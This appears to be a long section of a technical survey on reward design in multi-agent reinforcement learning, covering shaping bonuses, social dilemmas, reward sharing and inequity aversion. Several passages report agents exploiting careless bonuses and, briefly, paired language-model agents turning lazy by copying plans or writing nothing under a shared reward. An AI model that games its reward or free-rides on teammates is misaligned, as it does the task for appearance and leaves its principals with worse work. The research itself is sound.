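The researchers searched over rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for taking an action that the bird had not recently taken in that place. For an action last taken c steps ago, the second part was proportional to 1 − 1/c. The table gives averages over 200 simulated environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
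|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck because its model kept predicting worms where it had found them before. It did worse than a bird that wandered at random. The bird with the best reward had the same faulty model, but the novelty term in its reward made it keep checking the corridors.

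Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or incomplete information. They say an agent with enough time, a stable environment and an adequate view of it could learn the best behaviour from a reward that copies fitness. In a footnote to *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues, who include Singh, allow that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves.

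Whether an added motive helps can depend on its strength. In an experiment from the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues, only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions penalised thirst, although drinking had no direct value to the designer. The gain was greatest when a hungry agent received 0.04 less reward per step if it was also thirsty, and only a narrow range of penalties beat having none. Some rewards made agents value drinking so much that they ate less. Designers face a similar problem when they decide how strongly an agent should care about others.

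The framework extends to groups if the designer takes collective return as the measure of fitness, and later researchers have used simulated evolution to search for social rewards in this way. A perfect learner on its own needs no intrinsic reward, since its extrinsic reward already matches the designer's objective. But in a group, the designer has a reason to change the reward even for perfect learners, because each agent's extrinsic reward measures only its own success, and the agents may defect and leave the collective return low.

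### Bonuses that leave the game unchanged

Designers often add a bonus to a reward to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing what the agent should finally do. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives

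F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever it moves from state s to state s′. States that the designer thinks promising get a high potential, so the agent receives a bonus on entering them and pays it back on leaving. The discounted bonuses along any path add up to

Σₜ γᵗ [ γ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = −Φ(s₀)

because all the other terms cancel. (In an episode that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) The total depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

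Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added bonus may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on their paper, gives the example of a bicycle-riding agent that learned to ride in circles to collect a carelessly designed bonus. Under a potential-based bonus, an agent gains nothing by going round a loop. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that for algorithms such as Q-learning, the bonus has the same effect as adding the potentials to the agent's initial value estimates, which the agent can correct through experience.

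*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several agents. Whatever policies the others follow, the bonus changes agent i's return by −Φ(s₀), so the amount the agent could gain by switching policy stays the same. The game therefore keeps the same equilibria, however many agents receive such bonuses. But the bonuses change how the agents explore, so they can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

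Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe path worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky path, both agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they do not. The safe path and the two ways of matching are equilibria. In 100 runs of 100,000 episodes each, agents without a bonus learned to match 72 per cent of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100 per cent. A potential that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero, and the agents settled on the safe path instead, because mismatching was still not an equilibrium.

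They also tried a bonus that did not have the potential-based form. It gave the agents 10 points for entering the risky path and 30 for mismatching, so a mismatch earned them 30 points after the 10-point loss, compared with 20 for a match. The agents learned to mismatch. The bonus had created a bad equilibrium that did not exist in the original game.

Babes and colleagues used potential-based shaping in their repeated prisoner's dilemma. They set each state's potential to its long-run value when both players use Pavlov, and applied the shaping to one of two Q-learners. The shaped agent's 25th-percentile payoff rose from 1.51 to 2.25, while the median stayed at about 2.8, so the benefit came mainly from avoiding some of the worst runs. The benefit also depended on the partner learning fast enough. Against a partner that always cooperated, the shaped agent learned to exploit it as thoroughly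 as the unshaped agent did, and both earned 3.97 out of a possible 4.

A social preference, by contrast, changes what the agent gains by defecting. Suppose each player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 also values its partner's payoff with weight w. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is still worth 5, so cooperation is at least as good once w reaches 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. Two players with weights above 2/3 will therefore cooperate even if they never meet again, which no potential-based bonus could achieve. The same preference makes them easy to exploit, since each would also cooperate with a selfish partner that always defects, and receive a payoff of 0.

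### Three explanations for a collapse

A group of independent learners may collapse because of the game, the course of learning or the timing of the rewards, and each cause needs a different remedy.

In some games *no cooperative equilibrium exists*, meaning that at least one agent can gain by defecting from any cooperative arrangement. This is true of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and of a repeated one with a known last round. It can also be true of a longer game if the agents cannot see or remember who defected. Better learning algorithms don't help, because they only find the profitable defection sooner. The designer has to change the agents' rewards, for example with a social preference, or change the rules of the game.

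In other cases the problem is *a missed equilibrium*. The agents would keep cooperating if they started, but they learn to do something else. The worst runs in the experiment by Babes and colleagues are an example, and the SocialJax results suggest that open-map Harvest may be another. The designer may then need only a temporary change to training, such as a potential-based bonus, better training partners or a different learning algorithm. A social preference might also work, but it would change the agents' goals more than the problem requires.

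The remaining possibility is *a late payoff*. Cooperation would raise the agent's own total reward, but the benefit arrives too late for the agent to learn to pursue it. This can happen even to a lone agent. For example, a patch in the 2018 version of Harvest might have room for just two apples, one of which the agent has already eaten. If the agent leaves the other, the eaten apple grows back with a probability of 0.005 per step, so an agent that waits can eat about five apples in 1,000 steps. If it eats the last apple, it gets one now and no more. But with a γ of 0.99, the future apples have a discounted value of only 0.005 × 0.99 / 0.01, or about 0.5, while eating the last apple now is worth 1. Waiting has the higher discounted value only when γ is above about 0.995.

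An agent that strips such a patch is correctly following its discounted reward. A higher discount factor might prevent this, as might a reward that brings the later loss forward. Greater concern for others is not an obvious remedy, since no other agents are present. Foresight can also support cooperation between agents. *Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning* (2008) describes how self-interested agents can rationally punish others, even when this lowers their immediate reward, because the punishment sustains cooperation that later benefits them.

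A designer can tell these cases apart by training one new agent among partners that already cooperate and comparing its total extrinsic reward with what it would have earned by cooperating. If the agent learns to cooperate, the original group probably failed to find a cooperative equilibrium. If it defects and earns more, the cooperative arrangement was not an equilibrium. If it defects and earns less, a late payoff probably caused the defection. The partners have to respond to defection as they would in the arrangement being tested, because partners that always cooperate can be exploited even in games where a threat would have prevented it.

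## Where agents trained on their own reward collapse, and how much sharing prevents it

### Scarcity and aggression

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced sequential social dilemmas and studied how independent learners behave in them. The agents played in pairs, and each used a neural-network version of Q-learning and learned only from its own reward.

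In the first game, Gathering, an apple is worth 1 point and reappears a fixed time after an agent eats it, so the agents cannot destroy the supply. Each agent can fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for a while after two hits. Neither agent gains or loses points when this happens, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself until the rival returns.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples reappeared and how long a removed rival stayed away, then trained the agents for 40 million steps. Agents fired more often where apples were scarce or removals were long. The researchers then measured the payoffs when peaceful and aggressive policies played each other. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent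 facing an aggressive one gets none.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the radius was wider. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

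Changes to the learning settings also made the agents more likely to cooperate or defect. Defecting means firing the beam in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more | more |
| Larger store of past experience | less | less |
| Larger neural network | more | less |

A higher discount factor makes an agent more patient, so it gives later rewards more weight. In Gathering, this gives the agent more reason to be aggressive, because firing the beam takes time now but brings more apples later. This is surprising given the folk theorems, in which patience supports cooperation.

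Leibo and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking up apples, so agents with larger networks fought more. In Wolfpack, the harder skill is coordinating with a partner, so larger networks led to more cooperation. A designer therefore can't assume that more capable learners will be either more or less cooperative.

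### A commons that recovered without social preferences

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used an early form of Harvest, in which agents could destroy the apple supply. Apples grew back with a probability of up to 0.1 per step, twice the highest rate in the 2018 version. Twelve independent learners shared the map. The beam removed an agent from play for 25 steps, again without any direct reward or penalty.

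A lone agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. The group of twelve went through three phases, which the researchers call naivety, tragedy and maturity. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate what they found and left plenty to regrow. They got no benefit from the beam and stopped using it. Then they became good at finding apples. At the worst point, they stripped the map about 500 steps into each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

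The recovery began around episode 1,500. With apples scarce, agents discovered they could use the beam to remove a rival before it reached an apple they wanted. They gradually started doing this when apples were more plentiful too. The harvest rose as the fighting spread, because each hit stopped one agent from eating for 25 steps. The group eventually collected slightly more than it had at the start of training. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

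The agents in the two runs had the same rewards and learning algorithm, and none had a social preference. A rule of the game produced much of the effect that a designer might have sought from an added motivation, but it did so inefficiently. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter how many others used it, so the equilibrium was for every agent to fight. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not use the beam at all.

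Exclusion also affected who got the apples. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, it took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably there. It earned more than the other eleven, which generally depleted the rest of the map. An agent that controls a territory bears all the losses from overeating there, much like the agent that had the small map to itself.

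The researchers then gave everyone the beam again and added walls that divided the map into regions. Rewards were more unequal when each region had a single entrance, which made it easy to defend. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead eventually faded on a map with equal regions, but the other agents never caught up on a map where apples grew faster in one region.

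### Giving agents a share in one another's rewards

Du and colleagues doubt that training each agent on its own reward will produce good results for a group, and say that cooperation usually requires some additional mechanism. One of the simplest is *reward exchange*, in which each agent keeps a fixed share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i's reward after the exchange is

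rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ

When s is 1, each agent keeps all of its own reward. When s is 1/n, every agent receives the group's average, which amounts to a common team reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperators still get 3 each after the exchange, while an agent that exploits a cooperator keeps only 5s. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 > 5s, or s < 0.6. Against a defector, an agent gets 5 − 5s for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better if 5 − 5s > 1, or s < 0.8. These limits correspond to the weights of 2/3 and 1/4 in the previous section, because an agent that keeps a share s weighs its partner's payoff (1 − s)/s times as heavily as its own.

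Cooperation is the best choice in both cases only if s is below 0.6. The table gives an agent's reward after the exchange for three values of s.

| Agent's choice, partner's choice | s = 1 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Too little sharing can change the dilemma without solving it. In the middle column, agents share 30 per cent of the rewards, and the game becomes Chicken. This much sharing removes the fear of cooperating with a defector but leaves some of the greed, so each agent does best when it is the only one that defects.

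*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a game's *self-interest level* (s\*) as the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation remains the best choice for each of them, whatever the others do. A high level means that agents need to care only a little about one another. The level is 0.6 in the example above and 0.75 in the paper's own version of the prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5.

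They present reward exchange as a binding agreement between self-interested parties, such as villagers who contract to share part of the wood they cut. Unlike an altruistic preference, the agreement changes what each party receives. An altruist that cooperates with a defector earns 0 points, even if it values its partner's gain. Under an exchange with s = 0.6, the defector has to hand over 2 of its 5 points. But a designer who controls all the agents can have each one learn from rᵢ′ without transferring anything, and the effect on learning is the same.

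### An equilibrium or the only sensible choice

An earlier measure asks for less. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple α of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The *selfishness level* is the smallest α for which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes an equilibrium in which no player randomises. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, give a formula for two-player dilemmas in which players have a reason to exploit a cooperator:

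α = (T − R) / (2R − T)

T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, and R is the payoff for mutual cooperation. With T = 5 and R = 3, α is 2. A player's own payoff then has a weight of 1 + 2 = 3 and its partner's has a weight of 2, which is equivalent to keeping a share of 3/5. The two measures agree here because greed sets the limit in both.

The two measures give different results for the Stag Hunt. Its selfishness level is 0, since mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues find a self-interest level of 2/3 for their version, because an agent that expects its partner to defect needs a further reason to cooperate. Selfishness level measures only what it takes to create a good equilibrium, which learners may still miss. Sharing enough to satisfy the stricter self-interest level also removes the bad equilibrium, so it is the safer guide for independent learners.

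Apt and Schäfer find that the selfishness level of a standard tragedy of the commons is infinite. Players in such a model can take any amount of the resource, and at the group's optimum, taking very slightly more benefits the player but barely reduces the group's total. However much weight players give that total, some overuse is small enough to be worthwhile. Sharing can still bring players close to the optimum, but they reach it exactly only if they give everyone's payoff equal weight.

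Partial sharing can also produce partial cooperation. Willis and colleagues examine this in their later work with a public fund to which each player can give up to a dollar. Suppose there are five players, and the fund multiplies the first part of each contribution by 4 and the rest by 2 before dividing the money equally. The first part then returns 80 cents per dollar to every player, and the rest returns 40 cents per dollar. After the exchange, a player keeps a fraction s of any money it held back, so it will contribute the first part if s is below 0.8, but everything only if s is below 0.4.

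The share of reward that agents can keep also depends on group size, which can make the share misleading. Suppose defecting earns an agent 1 point and cooperating gives the others 3 points in total, split equally. The self-interest level is then 3/4 with two agents, 3/5 with three and 1/3 with seven, even though in all three groups an agent may count its own reward up to three times as heavily as each other agent's. If cooperating instead gives every other agent 3 points, the level stays at 3/4 in a group of any size, but the permitted weighting rises to 18 to 1 with seven agents. It is therefore useful to report both the share and the weighting.

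Who shares with whom also matters. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which each agent's cooperation helps only the next agent in a circle. With equal sharing, agents can keep 3/5 of their rewards. If each agent shares only with the agent whose choice affects it, they can keep 3/4.

### How much sharing two standard games need

These calculations require a payoff for every combination of choices, which Cleanup and Harvest do not have. Roesch and colleagues added α times the group's total reward to each agent's own reward in both games. They chose α by hand, and a value of 100 noticeably improved the collective return. But at that value, an agent's own reward has a weight of 101 and each other agent's has a weight of 100, so each agent is practically trained on a team reward. A designer cannot learn from this result how little sharing would have been enough.

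*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) looked for that minimum in three games from Melting Pot, a suite of test environments for groups of agents. Two of the games, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, each had up to seven players and episodes of 2,000 steps. Every agent had its own neural network and learned with PPO. The researchers ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

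The training curriculum had two parts. In the first, the agents kept all of their own rewards. Training began with a single player and added more until the group was complete, running for 9,000 episodes at each group size. This let the agents learn how the game worked before they had to deal with many others. In Clean Up, the researchers adjusted the growth of apples and pollution to the number of players, and started from an agent that already knew how to clean and harvest.

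In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four players sustained good harvests with all five random seeds, but harvests collapsed with five to seven players. As the group grows, each agent bears a smaller share of the loss from its own overeating. More players on the same map also put more pressure on the apples, so varying only the group size can't separate these two possible causes. But seven players later recovered on the same map when their rewards changed, so a sustainable harvest was still possible despite the crowding.

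Clean Up did not collapse in this way. By the end of this first part, three of the seven players were cleaning the river at the start of each episode. They left the river when apples appeared and came back only after pollution had again stopped apples from growing.

In the second part, the researchers reduced s in steps, training these selfish groups for another 9,000 episodes at each step. They deliberately started from selfish behaviour because, if agents abandon it at some level of sharing, cooperation is probably attractive from almost any starting point. For each game, they found the value of s with the highest average collective return, then took as their estimate the largest s whose return was not statistically worse.

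| Weight on own reward : each other agent's | Share kept, s | Commons Harvest, mean return (standard deviation) | Clean Up, mean return (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 5 : 2 | 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 2 : 1 | 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 5 : 3 | 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. An agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward splits the rest among the six others, so each gets only about 0.12. In Commons Harvest, an agent could therefore weigh its own reward two and a half times as heavily as each other agent's, but not three times. In Clean Up, the limit was between two and two and a half times.

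The extra sharing changed the division of labour in Clean Up. One of the players that had cleaned occasionally became a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples, so its reward came from its share of what the others collected. At s = 0.25, for example, a cleaner receives an eighth of a point for each apple another player eats.

The thresholds are approximate. The researchers tried only nine weightings, so the true limit could lie anywhere between two neighbouring values, and five seeds give only a rough idea of the variation. In Clean Up, the return at s = 0.29 counted as worse because its p-value was 0.06 and the cut-off was 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same estimate as Commons Harvest. The agents had also trained for longer by the time they reached each lower value of s, and the researchers acknowledge that longer training might change the results slightly.

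In a further experiment, the researchers took agents that had only played alone and put them straight into groups of seven. These agents did not learn to cooperate without sharing, but they did learn, more slowly, when s was slightly above the estimated range. The estimated thresholds therefore describe the sharing needed to get a group to abandon established selfish behaviour, and a designer who starts with inexperienced agents may need less.

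Willis and colleagues found that an agent in Commons Harvest earned more with a defecting policy however many others cooperated, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The SocialJax version of the game had looked more like a Stag Hunt. The two studies used different maps and policies, so both findings may be right. The larger groups in Commons Harvest had come from smaller ones that harvested sustainably, but they still collapsed. This suggests that the smaller groups' restraint was not an equilibrium once more players joined.

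### A game that only looked like a dilemma

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players and mushrooms of four colours. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the player that eats it. A green one gives 2 points, split among all the players, and a blue one gives 3 points, split among everyone except the eater. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

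In this game, the collective return fell slightly as agents exchanged more of their rewards. Willis and colleagues measured the payoffs and found that the group did best when one player defected and the rest cooperated. The game therefore fails their requirement that each additional cooperator help the group, although it resembles a social dilemma because a selfish player gets 1 point from a red mushroom and only 0.4 from a green one.

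Cooperating was also generally in each player's own interest. When a player eats a green mushroom, more green mushrooms grow, the others eat those, and the first player gets a share of the reward from each. These later rewards can outweigh the 0.6 points it gave up, but they arrive many steps afterwards and come from other players' actions, so it is hard to learn that eating the first mushroom led to them.

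PPO agents that started in a full group of five ate red mushrooms almost exclusively and earned little. Agents trained with a gradually increasing number of players learned to eat green ones. A green mushroom gives 2 points to a player on its own, or 1 point to each of two players, so an agent early in this training has an immediate reason to eat it. The immediate value falls as more players join, but by then the agents have experienced what eating green mushrooms leads to.

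In terms of the previous section's three diagnoses, the failure in Externality Mushrooms was a missed equilibrium made worse by late payoffs. Selfish agents also earned little in Commons Harvest, but the same gradual curriculum did not prevent the collapse there. Sharing rewards did not help in Externality Mushrooms. A low collective return alone therefore does not show that agents need a social preference.

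### Why not give the whole team one reward?

A team reward, which agents share in full, removes the conflict of interest between them because any action that raises the group's total is good for every agent. But agents learn more easily from individual rewards, according to Du and colleagues, even though those rewards create games with many poor equilibria.

Much of the difficulty is the credit-assignment problem, which Hughes and colleagues raised as an objection to rewarding every agent for the group's total. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "spurious rewards" for rewards that come from teammates' unseen behaviour. For example, an agent that moves into a corner just as an unseen teammate scores may learn to return to the corner.

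They also describe a *lazy agent* problem, which they observed when one central learner controlled two agents. Suppose two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one has become the better shot. When the weaker player shoots, the team scores less on average than it would if the better one shot. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting and never improves. It is doing what is best for the team's score in the short run, so its laziness isn't selfish.

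Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is to keep the team reward but train the agents' networks together. Each network estimates a value from what its own agent sees and does, and training adjusts the networks so that the sum of these values predicts the team's return. In two-player tasks such as fetching objects through a corridor, this worked much better than a central controller or independent learners with a team reward. In the hardest corridor task, though, one agent could still become lazy unless the two shared network weights. The method also requires joint training, which is unavailable when the agents have different owners.

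Partial sharing gives each agent a stronger signal about its own actions than full sharing does. In the experiment with agents that had only played alone, Willis and colleagues compared partial sharing, set at the self-interest level they had estimated, with a full team reward. Both led to cooperation in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, but the groups with partial sharing earned the most in both games. Willis and colleagues suggest that letting agents keep more of their own reward makes credit assignment easier and discourages laziness.

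A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose the rewards of seven agents vary independently and by the same amount. Under a team reward, an agent's own reward accounts for one seventh of the variance in the signal from which it learns. With a weighting of 5 to 2, the fraction is

5² / (5² + 6 × 2²) = 25/49

or about half. The agent still has a reason to care about the others, but it can see the results of its own behaviour much more clearly. Real agents' rewards are not independent, of course, and the experiment did not test this explanation separately from others.

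Even with a team reward, the seven agents in Commons Harvest together earned less than a single trained agent did on the same map. They would all have been better off if six of them had stayed out of the way and let the seventh harvest alone. The team reward had already removed the conflict between their interests, so the remaining problem was coordination, which more sharing could not solve.

Adding individual rewards into a team reward also loses information. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out that the individual rewards cannot be recovered from the total.

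Laziness also appears in language models that work in pairs. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which one agent plans the solution to a problem and another carries out the reasoning. Both learn from whether the final answer is correct. To measure each agent's contribution, they blocked the model's attention to one message and measured how much the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent often just copied or summarised the plan, or wrote nothing. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, slipped from 75.0 to 74.4 despite the training.

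The common reward was only part of the cause here. The training formula divided each conversation's signal by its number of turns, which favoured shorter conversations when the results were equally good, and conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded messages that influenced what came next, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. With all these changes, the score rose to 78.4.

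The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) still lists free-riding under a shared reward as an open problem for larger teams of language models. One method estimates each agent's contribution with Shapley values, which average the difference an agent makes across all the teams it could join. The number of possible teams doubles with each additional agent, and it is not yet clear whether approximations remain practical for teams of a hundred or more.

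## Guilt and envy as terms in the reward

An agent that shares rewards with others has a reason to value every point the others earn. People often seem to care instead about whether they get more or less than those around them. Economists call a dislike of such differences *inequity aversion*, and it has become the best-known social preference in multi-agent learning. Its two parts, guilt about being ahead and envy at being behind, lead agents to behave very differently, and each helps in a different kind of dilemma.

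### The economists' model

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed that player i in a group of n values an outcome at

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the player's own payoff. The second term, envy, adds up how far the player is behind each richer player, weighted by α. The third term, guilt, adds up how far the player is ahead of each poorer player, weighted by β. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the two terms from growing just because the group is larger. Players compare others' payoffs only with their own, so inequality between two other players doesn't bother them.

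In a two-player game, a richer player with a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a β of 1, it would be willing to burn a dollar just to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this so implausible that they require β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α, but assume it is at least as large as β because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. A poorer player with an α of 4 will give up a dollar if this costs the richer player at least 1.25 dollars.

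The table applies each term to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Agent's choice, partner's choice | Points | With guilt only (β = 0.6) | With envy only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When β is above 0.4, guilt makes cooperation the better reply to a cooperator, but defection is still the better reply to a defector, so the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Enough altruism or reward exchange would make cooperation the better reply to either. Envy alone worsens the dilemma, because a player who cooperates with a defector gets the low payoff and is also penalized for earning less than the defector.

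### The behaviour it was built to explain

Fehr and Schmidt wanted one model to explain experiments in which people seemed fair in some games and selfish in others. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. But in the studies Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Responders often rejected low offers.

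Envy explains the rejections. A responder who accepts a share s below one half values the outcome at s − α(1 − 2s), while rejecting is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts only if s is at least α / (1 + 2α), which is one third when α is 1. Even a selfish proposer has to make a fairly generous offer if it may face such a responder.

Players who dislike inequality can look completely selfish when several sellers compete for one buyer. In an experiment run in four countries, the buyer ended up with all the gains from trade within about six rounds. No single seller can prevent an unequal result, so even a seller who dislikes inequality prefers to win the sale.

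The experiments most relevant to learning agents are public-goods games. Each of *n* players decides how much money to put into a common fund, and every dollar contributed pays each player *a* dollars, where *a* is between 1/*n* and 1. The group gains from each dollar, but the contributor loses 1 − *a*. Contributing a dollar reduces the player's guilt by at most *β*, so a player with *a* + *β* below 1 contributes nothing.

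A few such players can stop everyone from contributing, because those who would otherwise contribute envy the free-riders. If k of the n players have a + β below 1 and k/(n − 1) is greater than a/2, nobody contributes in equilibrium. In a typical experiment with four players and an a of 0.5, one free-rider is enough, since 1/3 is greater than 1/4. This prediction fits the data fairly well. In the last round of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of 1,042 people contributed nothing.

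The result changes if players can pay to punish one another after seeing the contributions. About 80 per cent of the players contributed everything in the last round of an experiment of this kind by Fehr and Simon Gächter. Punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff, so selfish players would never do it, but envious players may do it to close the gap. Fehr and Schmidt show that a single enforcer can sustain full contributions from an otherwise selfish group if its own a + β is at least 1 and

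c < α / ((n − 1)(1 + α))

where c is the cost of taking one dollar from someone else. In a group of four, an enforcer with an α of 1.5 would punish if c were below 0.2. Envy therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain when players cannot punish free-riders and easier when they can.

Fehr and Schmidt used behaviour in the ultimatum game to estimate how guilt and envy vary among people, then checked the estimates against other games. By these estimates, only 2.56 per cent of random groups of four would have enough guilt in every member to cooperate without punishment, while 61.1 per cent could cooperate if punishment were possible. The model does less well in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another. It predicts that people will give either nothing or half, but in one study 60 per cent gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that guilt may not increase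 linearly with a player's lead over the other.

### From final payoffs to a running trace

The formula compares payoffs at the end of a game. Hughes and colleagues needed a version for Cleanup and Harvest, where agents earn rewards at different moments over 1,000 steps. Comparing rewards at a single step would be misleading, because two agents that took turns eating apples would appear unequal at every step even though they earned the same over time.

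They therefore gave each agent j a *trace*, a running total of its extrinsic rewards in which older rewards gradually fade:

eⱼᵗ = γλ eⱼᵗ⁻¹ + rⱼᵗ

Here γ is the usual discount factor and λ is another number the designer chooses. If γλ were 0.95, eating an apple would add 1 to the agent's trace, and that contribution would shrink to about 0.6 after ten steps and 0.08 after fifty.

At every step, the traces take the place of the final payoffs in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and the agent learns from the resulting *subjective reward*:

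uᵢᵗ = rᵢᵗ − αᵢ/(N − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} max(eⱼᵗ − eᵢᵗ, 0) − βᵢ/(N − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} max(eᵢᵗ − eⱼᵗ, 0)

The paper prints some indices in the guilt term incorrectly. The learning algorithm, A3C, needs no other change. But calculating uᵢ requires the whole group's rewards, and Hughes and colleagues also let every agent observe all the traces at each step. Researchers have since tried to design agents that don't need this information.

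Suppose that one of five agents has a trace of 10 and the other four have traces of 6. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. With these weights, the leader's guilt is

0.05/4 × (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 0.2

and the envy of each of the other agents is

5/4 × 4 = 5

The leader's guilt is small compared with the 1 point it gets for an apple. But each of the others loses as much from envy in one step as it would gain from five apples or lose by fining someone five times.

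A guilt penalty of 0.2 is small, but it recurs at every step until the gap closes. Eating another apple adds 0.05 to the leader's guilt at once and slightly less at each later step. With γλ at 0.95, these additions sum to 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1 before discounting, which cancels the reward for the apple. Envy accumulates in the same way, so neither weight is directly comparable with those of Fehr and Schmidt. On this rough conversion, a β of 0.05 corresponds to about 1 in their model and an α of 5 to about 100, whereas the highest α they attributed to any player was 4.

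Now suppose that the four trailing agents have envy but no guilt, and ignore the fading of the traces for one step. If one of the four eats an apple, it gains 1 point and its envy falls from 5 to 3.75, an improvement of 2.25. If it fines the leader instead, it loses 1 point and the leader loses 50. The agent no longer envies the leader, but it is 1 point behind each of the other three trailing agents, so its envy is again 3.75. The improvement is only 0.25 at that step, though its envy will be lower at later steps too. Envy thus gives an agent an extra reason to eat as well as a reason to fine, and eating brings the larger gain whenever an apple is within reach.

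The three bystanders do best of all. Their envy disappears and they pay nothing, so an agent may prefer to let somebody else fire.

### What guilt and envy did in the two games

Hughes and colleagues first tested the subjective reward in three small games for two agents in separate rooms. In one, the left-hand agent had all the apples and could press a button to send the uneaten ones to the other room. In another, the left-hand agent had twice as many apples as its neighbour and could add apples to the neighbour's room without losing anything itself. In the third, the right-hand agent had half as many apples as its neighbour and could remove all the neighbour's uneaten apples, but did not get them itself.

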